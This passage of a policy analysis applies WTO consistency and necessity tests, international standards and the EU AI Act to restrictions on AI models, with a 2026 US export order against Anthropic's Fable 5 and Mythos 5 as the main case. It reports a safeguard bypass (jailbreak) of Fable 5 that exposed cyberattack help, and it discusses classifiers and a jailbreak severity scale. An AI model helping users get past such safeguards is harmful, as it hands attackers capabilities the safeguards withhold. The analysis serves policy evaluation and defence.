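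The EU did worse on carbadox and olaquindox, two antimicrobial drugs that farmers mixed into piglets' feed and that also promoted growth. Carbadox was a known carcinogen, yet the EU allowed it. The EU argued that the drugs were not hormones, that farmers could buy them only in fixed doses, and that no alternative worked as well. The panel, with help from its experts, answered that the hormones also came in fixed doses, that an alternative drug was readily available, and that whether a substance was a hormone mattered little if it could cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that the EU's more lenient treatment of these drugs was unjustifiable.

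The Appellate Body still found no breach of Article 5.5. The panel had inferred a disguised trade restriction largely from the size of the gap in protection levels, borrowing an idea from the dispute over Japanese liquor taxes. The Appellate Body rejected the analogy because a large difference in health protection, unlike a large tax difference in favour of domestic goods, does not always help domestic producers. It also looked at the background to the ban, which included public anxiety about cancer, scandals over black-market veterinary drugs, and consumers' demands for drug-free meat. The EU had forbidden its own farmers to use the hormones for growth too. The Appellate Body did not accept that the real purpose was to keep out American and Canadian beef.

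The two rulings are hard to reconcile on the warning signals alone, because the hormone ban also involved an unjustifiable difference, a large gap and an inadequate risk assessment. The surrounding facts seem to be the most important contrast. The EU had a documented reason for its ban and imposed it on its own farmers. Australia had abandoned its draft recommendation without explaining why, and there were doubts about whether it was as strict with fish at home. Anyone applying the test to an AI restriction should therefore give such facts more weight than the number of warning signals.

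### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An analyst can ask the same questions about an AI restriction. A good example is the order that the US government issued in June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

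On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

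Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the bypass broke through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's unrestricted cyber abilities. He added that the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

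Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the few weaknesses Anthropic had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later covered the full Amazon report and said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

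### Was the order inconsistent?

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are comparable with Fable 5 in the sense used in the salmon case, because all three could help an attacker find flaws in software. The government left foreigners free to use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a particularly useful comparison because Anthropic makes both it and Fable 5, so hostility to the company cannot by itself explain why officials restricted only one of them. Kimi K2.7 is less useful because an American export order could not have stopped a Chinese company from supplying it.

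Whether the difference in treatment was justified depends on what the risk was. If the risk was the help that Amazon's researchers obtained, the government tolerated the same help from other models. But an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the individual flaws mattered less than someone getting past the safeguards on a much more capable system, since a bypass of GPT-5.5 would expose less. This is a coherent reason to treat the models differently, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

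The government would still need evidence that the bypass gave access to those greater abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a congressional letter asking the Commerce Department for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind its order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. Without the details of that evaluation, outsiders can see that the government's argument is plausible, but Anthropic's evidence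 is much more specific.

This case shares some of the salmon case's signals. The government treated models very differently, blocking one for all foreigners and leaving others alone. Americans could still legally use the restricted models, much as Australian salmon seemed to move freely within Australia. The order also covered British engineers and Anthropic's own staff, although the letter's stated concern was foreign military intelligence. And the government changed its mind within days, since Anthropic had told it about the release in advance and says it had explicit approval. But officials had received new information in the meantime, whereas Australia had pointed to none.

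Even if the order was inconsistent, this is poor evidence of protectionism. As with other export restrictions, the firm that lost sales was domestic, and because Anthropic had to shut the models down completely, American customers lost access too. The companies most likely to gain were rival developers, including foreign ones like Moonshot. The warning signals were designed for cases where a domestic industry benefits from keeping imports out. Here they may instead reflect officials' haste or their already bad relations with Anthropic. The government had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One official complained about the company in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

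Later events made the government look more consistent. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked for this limit, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes both companies' arrangements. The next very capable American model was therefore restricted too, although by request and not by order. The difference in form matters because a company can read a published rule and compare its own treatment with a competitor's. Lutnick had instead used a tool that lets his department impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter.

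### How the order ended

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

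By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said only that officials had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

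When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If the concern was that users could find those flaws, the classifier may have achieved little, and it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The classifier makes more sense if the aim was to keep suspicious requests away from the stronger model. The fix therefore fits the officials' description of the risk somewhat better than Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that the bypass was ever dangerous.

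### Comparing AI providers fairly

The argument over Fable 5 shows how much a comparison between models depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and all of them succeeded, which is good evidence that those tasks posed no special danger. But tasks that every model can do can't show whether a bypassed Fable 5 could have done more. To check the government's claim, an evaluator would choose tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete and try them on Fable 5 using the bypass. Every model would also need the same tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and the evaluator should fix the tasks before seeing any results.

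The models' safeguards must also be in the same state, because a difference can change the ranking. In this invented example, the figures are the share of attack tasks that testers complete with each model.

| Model | Safeguards off | As the public receives it | After a week of trying to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| B, hosted | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| C, open weights | 40% | 10% | 40% |

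Model A is the most capable, but it gives the public the least help with attacks. If the worry is ordinary misuse, a regulator who compares A without safeguards (80%) to B as the public receives it (30%) would restrict the wrong model. If the worry is that spies might steal the weights, the figures without safeguards are the right ones for both models. A comparison can be fair as long as the regulator uses the same column for every model and can explain why that column fits the risk. CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models need the same care.

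Model C's last figure is as high as its first because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix their copies. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, and it deployed its new classifier in under three weeks. These are real differences in control, similar to those that justified the EU's lenient treatment of hormones given by vets. A government could reasonably be stricter about releasing open weights if it were equally strict with American and Chinese developers. For data leaks, it should be stricter with hosted services, because they receive users' data.

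Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The comparison with existing tools is sensible in principle and would have helped Anthropic in June. But if every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one scores low, and attackers could still end up with far more help than they had two years earlier. Regulators could avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline as well as with current ones.

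### Convenient comparisons and equal restrictions

Because one shared risk makes two situations comparable, a determined complainant can nearly always find an inconsistency. The EU protested that its opponents had picked one or two substances out of the 10,000 to 15,000 veterinary medicines it authorised. An exporter of AI models could point to hacking manuals, search engines or commercial software for testing network security, which are all legal even though they help attackers. Some of these comparisons would be as unreasonable as the one with broccoli. A government can also defend itself with selective comparisons, for instance by comparing a foreign model with the most heavily safeguarded domestic one and leaving out a domestic open-weight model that performs worse.

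A better method is to define the risk first and then include every model that presents it above a stated level. The government can still treat some of them differently if it gives a reason for each exception. If officials restrict one model this week because they have just received a report about it, their failure to restrict a similar one at the same time is weak evidence of protectionism. If the difference persists for a year after they have tested both, it is much harder to excuse.

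Another defect of the test is that a government can pass it by becoming stricter. The EU could have removed its inconsistency by admitting hormone-treated beef. Instead, it withdrew its approval of carbadox and olaquindox in 1998 and kept the hormone ban, so American cattle farmers gained nothing. Anthropic similarly warned in June that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Some officials already seemed to want a broader rule. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. If the government applied such a rule evenly, a complainant would have no case under a test like Article 5.5, however many useful models the rule kept off the market.

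## Necessity and less restrictive alternatives

A government can restrict all comparable AI models equally and still damage trade more than its safety aim requires. The necessity test is whether a less restrictive measure that the government could realistically have used would have given the same protection. If so, safety does not explain the extra restriction. The GATT, the TBT Agreement and the SPS Agreement each contain a version of this test. These versions differ in what an alternative must achieve and who must prove it.

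### Three versions of the test

GATT Article XX excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", and GATS Article XIV also uses the word "necessary". The leading interpretation of that word comes from a dispute over Korean beef sales. Quimbee's *Korea—Measures Affecting Imports of Fresh, Chilled, and Frozen Beef* describes a 1990 Korean law that made small retailers choose between selling domestic and imported beef. Most chose domestic. Korea said the law stopped shopkeepers from passing off cheap imported beef as Korean. It lost in 2000 because it used inspections, record-keeping and fines against similar fraud in other businesses, such as restaurants, and could not show that these would fail in shops.

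That ruling placed "necessary" on a scale between "indispensable" and merely "making a contribution to" an aim, much closer to "indispensable". To decide where a measure falls, a tribunal weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how the measure affects trade. If the measure seems necessary, the tribunal then compares it with the alternatives.

TBT Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", taking into account the risks of not fulfilling it. The tribunal compares the rule with each proposed alternative. An alternative may work in a completely different way if its overall contribution to the objective is equivalent.

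Under SPS Article 5.6 and its footnote, a measure is too restrictive only if there is another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the government's chosen level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive to trade.

| | GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV | TBT Article 2.2 | SPS Article 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the alternative must achieve | An equivalent contribution that still lets the government reach its chosen level of protection | A contribution equivalent to what the challenged rule makes | The government's chosen level of protection |
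| How much milder it must be | Less trade-restrictive | Less trade-restrictive | Significantly less trade-restrictive |
| Who must prove what | The government proves necessity, the complainant proposes alternatives, and the government rebuts them | The complainant makes the case, normally with alternatives, and the government rebuts it | The complainant proves all three conditions, and the government rebuts them |

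When a rule falls short of its declared aim, the TBT Agreement requires an alternative only to match what the rule actually achieves, while the SPS Agreement requires it to reach the declared level of protection, even though the challenged measure does not.

Under all the agreements, the complainant has to propose the alternatives, since no government could rule out every measure that someone might imagine. The government can answer that a proposed alternative would not reach its chosen level of protection or is not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, if the government cannot carry it out, or if it brings prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

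### A ban that passed

Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres shows that even a complete import ban can be necessary. Brazil wanted to reduce the risks from waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible", and argued that even a small contribution to this aim would justify the ban. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, holding that because a ban restricts trade so severely, it must be apt to make a material contribution to its aim.

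The WTO tribunals found that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres could reduce tyre waste. If drivers bought new tyres instead, which last longer, they would throw tyres away less often. If they bought Brazilian retreads, used tyres already in the country would be reused. The EU objected that nobody had estimated how much the ban would reduce waste. The WTO Appellate Body said that estimates would have been very useful, but that a tribunal may rely on qualitative reasoning if evidence supports its assumptions. A tribunal may also count benefits that take years to appear.

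The EU proposed two kinds of alternative to Brazil's ban. Some, such as encouraging local retreading and collecting old tyres, were already part of Brazil's policy and worked alongside the ban, so replacing the ban with them would have weakened the policy. Others dealt with tyres after they had become waste. Landfills can leak toxic substances, burning tyres can release toxic fumes, and recycling was too expensive to handle many tyres. The WTO Appellate Body held that a tribunal must consider the risks an alternative creates, and that preventing waste served Brazil's aim better than managing it.

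The ban therefore passed the necessity test, although Brazil still lost because of its exemption for neighbouring countries. The panel assessed the ban's contribution as if the exemption did not exist. The Appellate Body accepted this because the parties had argued the case that way, but noted that a panel could have examined the two together. That would be the better method for an AI restriction, since a ban with a large gap may protect very few people.

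### Alternatives that failed

Australia requires cigarettes to come in uniform packs without logos. Several tobacco-exporting countries challenged the rule under the TBT Agreement and proposed four alternatives. According to the Third World Network, a WTO panel found in 2018 that none of the four would contribute as much to Australia's public health goal as plain packaging did within the country's wider tobacco policy. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed the findings on two of them, a minimum purchase age of 21 and higher tobacco taxes.

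*WTO Appellate Board rules in favour of Australia over tobacco plain packaging* (Raja, 2020) reports that the Appellate Body found a mistake in the panel's reasoning: if a tax could reduce smoking by a similar amount, it did not matter that the tax left attractive packs on the shelves. The complainants still lost, because they had not shown that either of their proposed alternatives was less trade-restrictive. The Appellate Body pointed out that Australia imports all its tobacco, so any measure that reduces smoking as much as plain packaging will reduce the volume of imports by as much.

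On this reasoning, a complainant can hardly ever win when any use of a product causes the harm and every unit is imported. Many countries import all their most capable AI models, so a complainant would face the same problem if one of them restricted chatbots to reduce the time children spend with them. But most AI safety restrictions are meant to make use safer rather than to reduce it. A provider whose model refuses to write malicious software can sell as many subscriptions as before. Someone challenging such a restriction therefore has more room than the tobacco exporters had to propose a milder measure.

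An alternative must also be definite enough to compare with the restriction. In the online betting dispute, the panel found the American ban unnecessary because the United States had refused to hold talks with Antigua. According to the WTO's published conclusions, the Appellate Body reversed this finding. It reasoned that nobody can know in advance what talks will produce, so a tribunal cannot compare them with a ban. Antigua had proposed nothing else that would have worked, so the ban passed the necessity test. Refusing to negotiate can still count against a government under the chapeau, as it did in the shrimp dispute.

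An AI safeguard that already exists is an alternative to a restriction because evaluators can measure how much misuse it prevents, but a developer's offer to discuss better safeguards is not.

### When the level of protection decides the case

Australia restricted New Zealand apples to keep out fire blight and a small fly, the apple leafcurling midge. It aimed to reduce the risk "to a very low level, but not to zero". For fire blight, New Zealand proposed that Australia require only that the apples be mature and free of symptoms. For the midge, it proposed inspecting 600 apples from each lot and treating the lot if inspectors found any midges. Australia required either inspecting 3,000 apples from each lot or fumigating every lot.

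The panel accepted both alternatives, largely because it thought Australia had exaggerated the risks. In 2010 the WTO Appellate Body overturned this part of the ruling. Showing that a government overestimated a risk does not prove that a milder measure would reduce it to the chosen level. The panel should have worked out for itself what risk would remain under each alternative, although when it reviews a risk assessment it must not replace the government's scientific judgement with its own. Experts had described the chance of fire blight spreading from such apples as "extremely low" and "hard to imagine", among other terms. But the panel never made a finding on the overall risk, and the Appellate Body could not settle the question.

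Australia's wording was at least usable, because its risk scale placed "very low" between "negligible" and "low", so evidence could show whether an alternative was good enough. Korea chose a level of protection that was much harder to apply. It restricted Japanese food after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan proposed testing food for caesium alone and rejecting anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram. A panel found that this would keep a Korean consumer's yearly radiation dose from food below 1 millisievert, even if all their food came from Japan. In Japan's worst case, the dose was 0.94 millisieverts.

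Korea answered that 1 millisievert was only its upper limit. It also wanted radioactivity in food to be no higher than in the ordinary environment, and contamination to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The panel accepted this description of Korea's aim but then tested Japan's proposal mainly against the 1 millisievert limit. Korea won on necessity in *Korea* (2019) because the WTO Appellate Body found that the panel should have tested the proposal against all three elements or explained why some did not count. The Appellate Body did not decide whether caesium testing would have been enough.

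The result is uncomfortable because "as low as reasonably achievable" describes an effort rather than an outcome, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could prove that an alternative meets it. The panel had also noted a lack of evidence that Korea followed this principle before the dispute. In the same ruling, the WTO Appellate Body repeated that governments must state their level of protection precisely enough for a tribunal to apply the test. It expects panels to give weight to a level that the government set in advance and has expressed consistently. If the wording is too vague, a panel may infer the level from what the government does. These rules are sensible, but a panel has to apply them openly, and the panel in this case had not done so.

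### Do tribunals really balance?

Regan, who wanted judges to consider a measure's purpose openly, argued in 2007 that the weighing and balancing in these rulings is a myth. A tribunal that truly balanced would ask whether the last bit of safety justifies the lost trade, which it cannot do if governments are free to choose their own level of protection. On his reading, a measure fails only if a milder one would have achieved the same level. Korea's beef law fits this account, because it failed on the ground that ordinary policing could have done the same job.

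The best reply is in the tyres ruling, issued later that year. The EU complained that the panel had claimed to weigh the factors but had not done so. The WTO Appellate Body answered that weighing is a "holistic operation" leading to an overall judgement, and it saw no error in the panel's view that the ban's contribution to its goal outweighed its effect on trade. It also said that a ban that contributed only marginally would fail. That is a form of balancing, since a less restrictive measure with the same small contribution might pass.

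Regan's account still predicts the results better. In none of the disputes in this section did a tribunal condemn an effective measure only because it restricted trade too much. The requirement of a material contribution can also be explained without balancing, because a ban that does almost nothing for safety probably has another purpose. Judges may balance less openly when they decide what level of protection a government really wants. In the beef dispute, the Appellate Body assumed that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, not eliminate it, since eliminating it would probably have required banning imports. Ordinary policing was enough to meet that lower aim.

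### Measuring an AI restriction

A restriction's contribution to safety is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that still happens with it. For misuse, an analyst can estimate this by multiplying three numbers: the yearly harm from the kind of access the restriction covers, the share of misuse the restriction blocks, and the share of the blocked users who do not find a substitute. The last number is easy to forget and can be very small.

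The burden on trade includes foreign providers' lost sales, compliance costs and time spent waiting for approval. Delays are especially harmful in AI. GLM-5.2 lost its lead among open-weight models to Kimi K3 in less than two months, so a three-month review could have outlasted that lead. If a developer gives its weights away, sales are a poor measure, so an analyst would have to look at downloads, hosting fees and the businesses that use the model.

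In a hypothetical example, a foreign developer charges domestic cloud companies a fee to host its open-weight model. Criminals who use these hosts cause $40 million of harm a year. The government could ban hosting the model, or it could require hosts to check customers' identities and screen their requests, which would stop 80% of the misuse. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Hosting ban | Screening duty |
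|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if criminals have no substitute | 40 | 32 |
| Harm avoided if 90% of those stopped use copies hosted abroad | 4 | 3.2 |
| Foreign developer's lost fees | 50 | 5 |

If there are no substitutes, the ban avoids 8 million more in harm than screening does, but costs the developer 45 million more in fees. A tribunal that actually weighed the harm avoided against the cost might reject the ban. On Regan's account, the government can keep the ban by choosing a level of protection that screening cannot reach.

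If copies are available abroad, the ban prevents only a tenth of the harm, and its advantage over screening shrinks to 0.8 million. The developer still loses the same amount. The government would struggle to argue that the ban makes a material contribution, and a complainant could reasonably say that screening works about as well.

The case therefore depends heavily on how many people switch. If only half did, the ban would avoid 20 million and screening would avoid 16 million, which would make the ban much easier to defend. A skilled criminal group can rent a server in another country within minutes or run the model on its own machines, while a teenager experimenting with malicious software may give up. The government might also argue, as Brazil did, that the ban is part of a wider policy that includes blocking foreign hosts. It would then need evidence that the blocking works.

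Copies abroad matter much less if the restriction protects the people who have to obey it. Suppose a government bans its officials from sending confidential files to a foreign chatbot because it fears the provider will read them. Unlike criminals facing a ban on the tools they use, most officials have no reason to look for a way around the rule, so it may prevent nearly all of the harm.

An alternative must also be practical for the government that would run it. In the tyres case, the WTO Appellate Body took into account that some ways of managing waste need money, technology and expertise that a country may lack. A small country could likewise argue that it lacks the resources to test every new model, though that defence is weaker if the country can rely on published evaluations by British or American institutes. The government may also point to risks in the alternative. Screening, for instance,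 requires cloud companies to inspect their customers' requests, some of which will be private.

### Vague aims and zero risk

A party that proposes an alternative must show that it achieves the government's level of protection. If that level is zero risk, only a ban can achieve it, because any useful AI model carries some risk even with tests, filters or reporting duties. A government that sets this aim has in effect ruled out the alternatives before they are compared.

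Some governments want zero risk, as France did with asbestos, and WTO law lets them choose it. A tribunal can still check whether a government's actions match its stated aim. If a government bans a foreign model to eliminate the risk of cyberattacks but allows domestic models that help attackers just as much, its actual level of protection is lower than it claims, and alternatives that meet that lower level should be enough. The tribunal can also check whether the ban makes a material contribution to its aim. A ban that criminals can easily evade does not come close to zero risk either, so the stated aim cannot explain why the government chose a ban over screening.

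A vague aim causes a different problem, because nobody can tell whether an alternative meets it. A complainant could not test an alternative against "AI must be trustworthy", and "as safe as reasonably achievable" would repeat the difficulty in the Korean case. A government can set a testable level of protection without using numbers. For example, it could say that a model must not make a beginner significantly better at breaking into computer networks than free tools already do. Researchers could then give one group of beginners the model with a proposed safeguard and another group only the free tools, and compare how they perform. People would still argue about what counts as "significantly" better, but they would have evidence to use.

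### Weights that nobody can recall

Many milder measures work after something has gone wrong. A government can require providers to report incidents, pay for damage, or fix or withdraw a dangerous model. These are serious alternatives to banning a hosted model because the provider can stop harm from continuing, though some may happen before it reacts. For example, when the US government objected to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off and had a new safeguard in place less than three weeks later.

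These measures achieve much less once a developer has published a model's weights. An incident report may warn potential victims and a fine may deter the next developer, but neither removes the model from a criminal's computer. The tyres ruling supports a government that would rather prevent a dangerous release than respond to one, because it did not require Brazil to let waste pile up and then manage it.

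This argument is much stronger before release than afterwards. Once thousands of people have the weights, neither a ban nor an incident report can prevent the release. Nobody can recall the copies, so substitutes will remain available, which then counts against the ban. A government defending a ban on weights that are already public would have to show how much harm the ban could still prevent, for example by keeping the model out of products that many people use.

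The developer's home government may be able to delay publication, but a government that only controls imports usually cannot, since the developer can publish the file from its own country. An importing government therefore cannot justify its ban by citing the harm that stopping the release would have prevented.

Instead of permanently banning release, the home government could require a safety evaluation first, or let the developer offer hosted access for several months while outside researchers look for dangerous abilities. If they found none, the developer could publish the weights. Whether this protects as well as a ban depends on how much the researchers are likely to miss. Staged release is a strong alternative if dangerous abilities usually show up within a few months of use. But hosted access will not reveal abilities that people discover only after modifying the weights, and if that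 happens often, the government has a better case for waiting.

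## International standards, testing and the EU AI Act

Governments can avoid much of the argument over whether their rules are necessary by following an international standard. SPS Article 3.2 presumes that a measure conforming to such a standard is necessary and lawful. TBT Article 2.5 presumes that a product rule following one creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, provided the rule pursues an aim named in the agreement, such as human safety. A complainant can try to rebut these presumptions but is at a disadvantage.

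Both agreements also require governments to base their rules on relevant international standards, with exceptions. SPS Article 3.3 lets a government choose more protection than the standard gives if it has a scientific justification. TBT Article 2.4 lets a government depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate aim, and another member can ask the government to explain its rule.

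In the hormones dispute, the standards came from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body set up by two United Nations agencies. Its standards for five of the six hormones would have allowed the treated beef. The panel treated stricter protection as an exception that the EU had to justify, but the WTO Appellate Body held that it was a right. The complainants therefore had to show that the EU had not met the conditions for using that right. Departing from Codex did not by itself put the EU in breach, but the EU still lost because it lacked an adequate risk assessment.

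### A quarrel over the word "sardines"

European law reserved the name "preserved sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found mainly in the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru canned a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard let sellers call the Pacific fish sardines if they added a qualifier, such as the name of a country or region.

Peru won before the WTO Appellate Body in 2002. The EU could not claim that its rule was based on the Codex standard, because the rule contradicted it. The EU argued that the standard was unsuitable because European shoppers expected "sardines" to mean the European species. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so. Shoppers in most EU countries had not always linked the word to a single species, and the qualifier would tell them what they were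 buying. The EU changed its rule the following year.

The Codex standard served much like a proposed alternative in a necessity case. It was a milder rule that already existed, and the EU's reason for rejecting it failed. But the ruling also gave considerable legal force to a text that Codex had adopted as voluntary. The EU objected that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus, and the Appellate Body held that the TBT Agreement did not require consensus.

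### Which bodies count as international

The SPS Agreement names Codex and two other organisations, one for animal diseases and one for plant pests, as sources of standards. Because the TBT Agreement does not name any organisations, tribunals have had to decide which bodies qualify as sources.

They did so in the dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its label on the standard of a dolphin conservation programme that several countries had set up by treaty. The panel agreed that this was an international standard, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2012. It held that a body must have recognised activities in standardisation and must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin programme only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called this a formality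 but did not prove it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) would probably pass this test because they admit national bodies from around the world. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, would fail it, as would a body run by a few leading AI companies or a set of tests that the British and American institutes agreed. Such a group might write better tests than ISO, but a government could not use them to claim the presumption.

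### Does AI have a Codex?

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and report that companies are unsure which to follow.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one of the best-known AI standards. It describes a management system in which a company sets an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. A certificate shows that the company runs such a system, but not how much help a model gives to a hacker, and the standard sets no limit on that help. Many Codex standards are more specific and set the maximum residue of a substance in a food. Codex also recommends methods of sampling and analysis, so a laboratory can test whether a shipment passes.

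The gap is widest for the most capable models. The EU already requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce systemic risks. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of compliance that standards would.

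A government that restricts a model because of its hacking abilities therefore has no international standard to follow like the one for sardines. A complainant can't accuse it of ignoring such a standard, but the government also gets no presumption in its favour, so it has to defend the restriction with its own evidence.

### Checking products and accepting other countries' checks

A fair rule can still keep imports out if the procedure for checking compliance is slow, expensive or closed to foreigners. Articles 5 and 6 of the TBT Agreement cover conformity assessment, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule. Ko (2026), a Korean trade official, explains how these articles work in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*.

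Article 5 requires governments to give foreign suppliers access to these procedures on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers "in a comparable situation". Under a 2020 ruling on Russian rules for Ukrainian railway equipment, whether situations are comparable depends partly on whether the regulator can verify compliance. Russia had argued that its inspectors could not safely visit Ukraine. Similarly, if an AI developer's home government refused to let foreign evaluators inspect a model, an importing country could argue that the developer was not in a comparable situation to one whose models could be inspected.

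The procedure must also be no stricter than needed to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that the product complies. Ko explains that how strict it needs to be depends on the damage a non-compliant product could do, so a medical device can need more checking than an ordinary toy. If the supplier's own declaration would give as much confidence as a factory inspection, requiring the inspection may be an unnecessary obstacle. Governments must also work quickly, publish the normal processing time, ask only for information they need and protect trade secrets.

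To reduce duplicate testing, Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to accept, whenever possible, the results of another country's procedures if they are satisfied that those procedures give as much assurance as their own. Governments can also sign agreements to recognise each other's tests. Accepting a foreign test is a smaller step than accepting a foreign rule, because a country can trust a British laboratory's measurement and still apply its own limit to the result.

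Governments have rarely accepted each other's food rules as equivalent. SPS Article 4 requires an importing country to do so if the exporter objectively demonstrates that its different measures achieve the importer's level of protection. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995. They blame the structure of the duty, which in effect lets the importer refuse until the exporter has proved its case, and argue that little will change unless regulators trust each other.

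Delev and Greaves Siew also discuss an importer whose own rules fall short of its declared level of protection. On one reading, the exporter must still reach the declared level. They prefer a reading under which the exporter only has to match what the importer's rules achieve. Otherwise, a government could declare an ambitious level and use it to turn away countries with rules as good as its own.

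### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

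Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system complies with the Act. In most cases outside regulated products, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management system and documentation, signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark, the EU's general mark of conformity. In other cases, a notified body, which is a testing and certification organisation that an EU country has designated, has to check the system. A foreign organisation can do this work only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

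| High-risk system | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever checks the product under existing safety law | 2 August 2028 |

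Harmonised standards turn the Act's general duties into technical instructions. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write them, reviews the results and cites the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider following a cited standard meets the duties it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they lose this presumption. A biometrics company that does so must also pay a notified body to check its system, even if it could otherwise have done the check itself.

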